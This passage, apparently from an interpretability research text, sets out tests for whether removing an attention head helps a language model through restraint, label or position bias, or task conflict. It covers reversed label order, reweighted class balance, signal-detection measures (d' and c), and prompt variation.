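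| Other tasks | Accuracy changes mainly on tasks with the same answer labels | Helps where the suppressed answer is right and harms where it is wrong | At least one task suffers more than it does from removing random heads | The effect on each task changes if other heads are also missing |
| Reversed label order | Help turns into harm when the right answer moves to the favoured label | Little change | Little change | The gain may change without following any label |
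| Changed class balance | The gain shrinks and then reverses as the favoured answer becomes more common | Little change if the head restrains both answers equally | Little change if the conflict affects both answers equally | No firm prediction |
| Other prompts | The gain persists while the labels stay the same | The effect depends on what the model already predicts | The gain persists across wordings of the task | The gain disappears or reverses |

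Ordinary text is most useful for testing whether a head restrains the model's predictions. McDougall and colleagues found that removing L10H7 from GPT-2 small raised the loss on such text and made predictions more concentrated. A rise in loss alone doesn't show restraint, because removing a bias that suits ordinary text or a compromise between tasks would also raise the loss. If the loss falls on new text of the kind the model was trained on, the head was probably poorly trained, and neither restraint nor a successful compromise explains the fall. For a chat model, the text should include conversations, since later stages of training adjusted the model to them.

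On other tasks, the experimenter needs a matched control for each task, because removing heads often does some damage. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) tested the removal of one group of heads on eight further tasks. On seven, it did less damage than removing random heads typically does, and on the eighth it did about the same. A drop in accuracy on these tasks would therefore not have been evidence of a conflict. For the heads that Nguyen and colleagues selected, the key experiment would be to remove each set and test the model on the other three tasks. If this never does more damage than removing random heads, the conflict explanation loses much of its support, though the conflict could be with an untested task.

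Reversing the label order tests whether a head favours a letter or a position. If a head favours "A", removing it should help when the right answer is labelled B and hurt when the same answer is labelled A. To distinguish a letter preference from a position preference, the experimenter can keep the options in place and change only their letters. The task should be neither too easy nor too hard for the model. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites a study of four commercial models in which position bias was detectable only when accuracy was roughly 60% to 95%.

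A model's answers can become more consistent without becoming more accurate. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) examines a method that combines the answers a model gives when a question's options are in their original order and when they are reversed. The method made answers depend less on the order, but partly by producing the same wrong answer in both orders. An experimenter should therefore count right answers in both orders as well as answers that change between them.

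The experimenter can change the class balance by reweighting the existing results, as long as the labels' frequencies don't appear in the prompt. Suppose removing a head lowers the share of "yes" answers from 90% to 83% on questions where "yes" is right, and from 40% to 28% where "no" is right. Accuracy rises from 75% to 77.5% if the two kinds of question are equally common, but falls from 84% to 80.8% if "yes" is right on 80% of the questions.

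Like AUROC, signal detection theory can separate a shift in the decision threshold from a change in the ability to tell the two kinds of question apart, but it needs only the model's answers. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the formulas:

$$d'=z(H)-z(F)\qquad\qquad c=-\tfrac12\big(z(H)+z(F)\big)$$

$H$ is the share of questions the model answers "yes" when "yes" is right, $F$ is the share it answers "yes" when "no" is right, and $z$ converts a share into standard deviations of a normal distribution. Sensitivity, $d'$, measures how well the model separates the two kinds of question. The criterion, $c$, measures its bias against answering "yes". In the example, $d'$ stays at 1.54 while $c$ rises from −0.51 to −0.19, as expected if the head only pushed the model towards "yes". A fixed bias can't change $d'$, so a rise in $d'$ would mean that the head had been making the model worse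 at separating the two kinds of question.

This separation works fairly well in language models. In *Represented but misread* (2026), models judged whether a text was written by AI. Changing the order of the answer options moved $c$ by an average of 0.78 and $d'$ by only 0.16. The models were also told that either 20% or 80% of the texts were by AI. In a third of the comparisons, the stated percentage made no difference to $c$ because the model gave nearly every text the same answer. For the same reason, a model that almost always answers "yes" is unsuitable for testing a head.

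Researchers can test whether a gain depends on context by asking the same questions with different wording, format or examples. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) ranked heads by how much they led a model to rely on a familiar name after the names were swapped. On prompt templates not used for the ranking, removing the top ten heads lowered the rate of such errors from 75.0% to 66.9%, or 13 fewer errors in 160 answers. The ranking also carried over to other ways of swapping the names, though the size of the effect varied. These results suggest that the gain doesn't depend strongly on the prompt, but it is small enough to need a paired test.

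Even when removing a head also improves outputs on other prompts, the improvement can depend on which other heads are present. To test this, the experimenter can remove the head both from the intact model and from versions that already lack some other heads. The heads that gating identifies as interfering also change between fits, so the experimenter should repeat the search on different questions.
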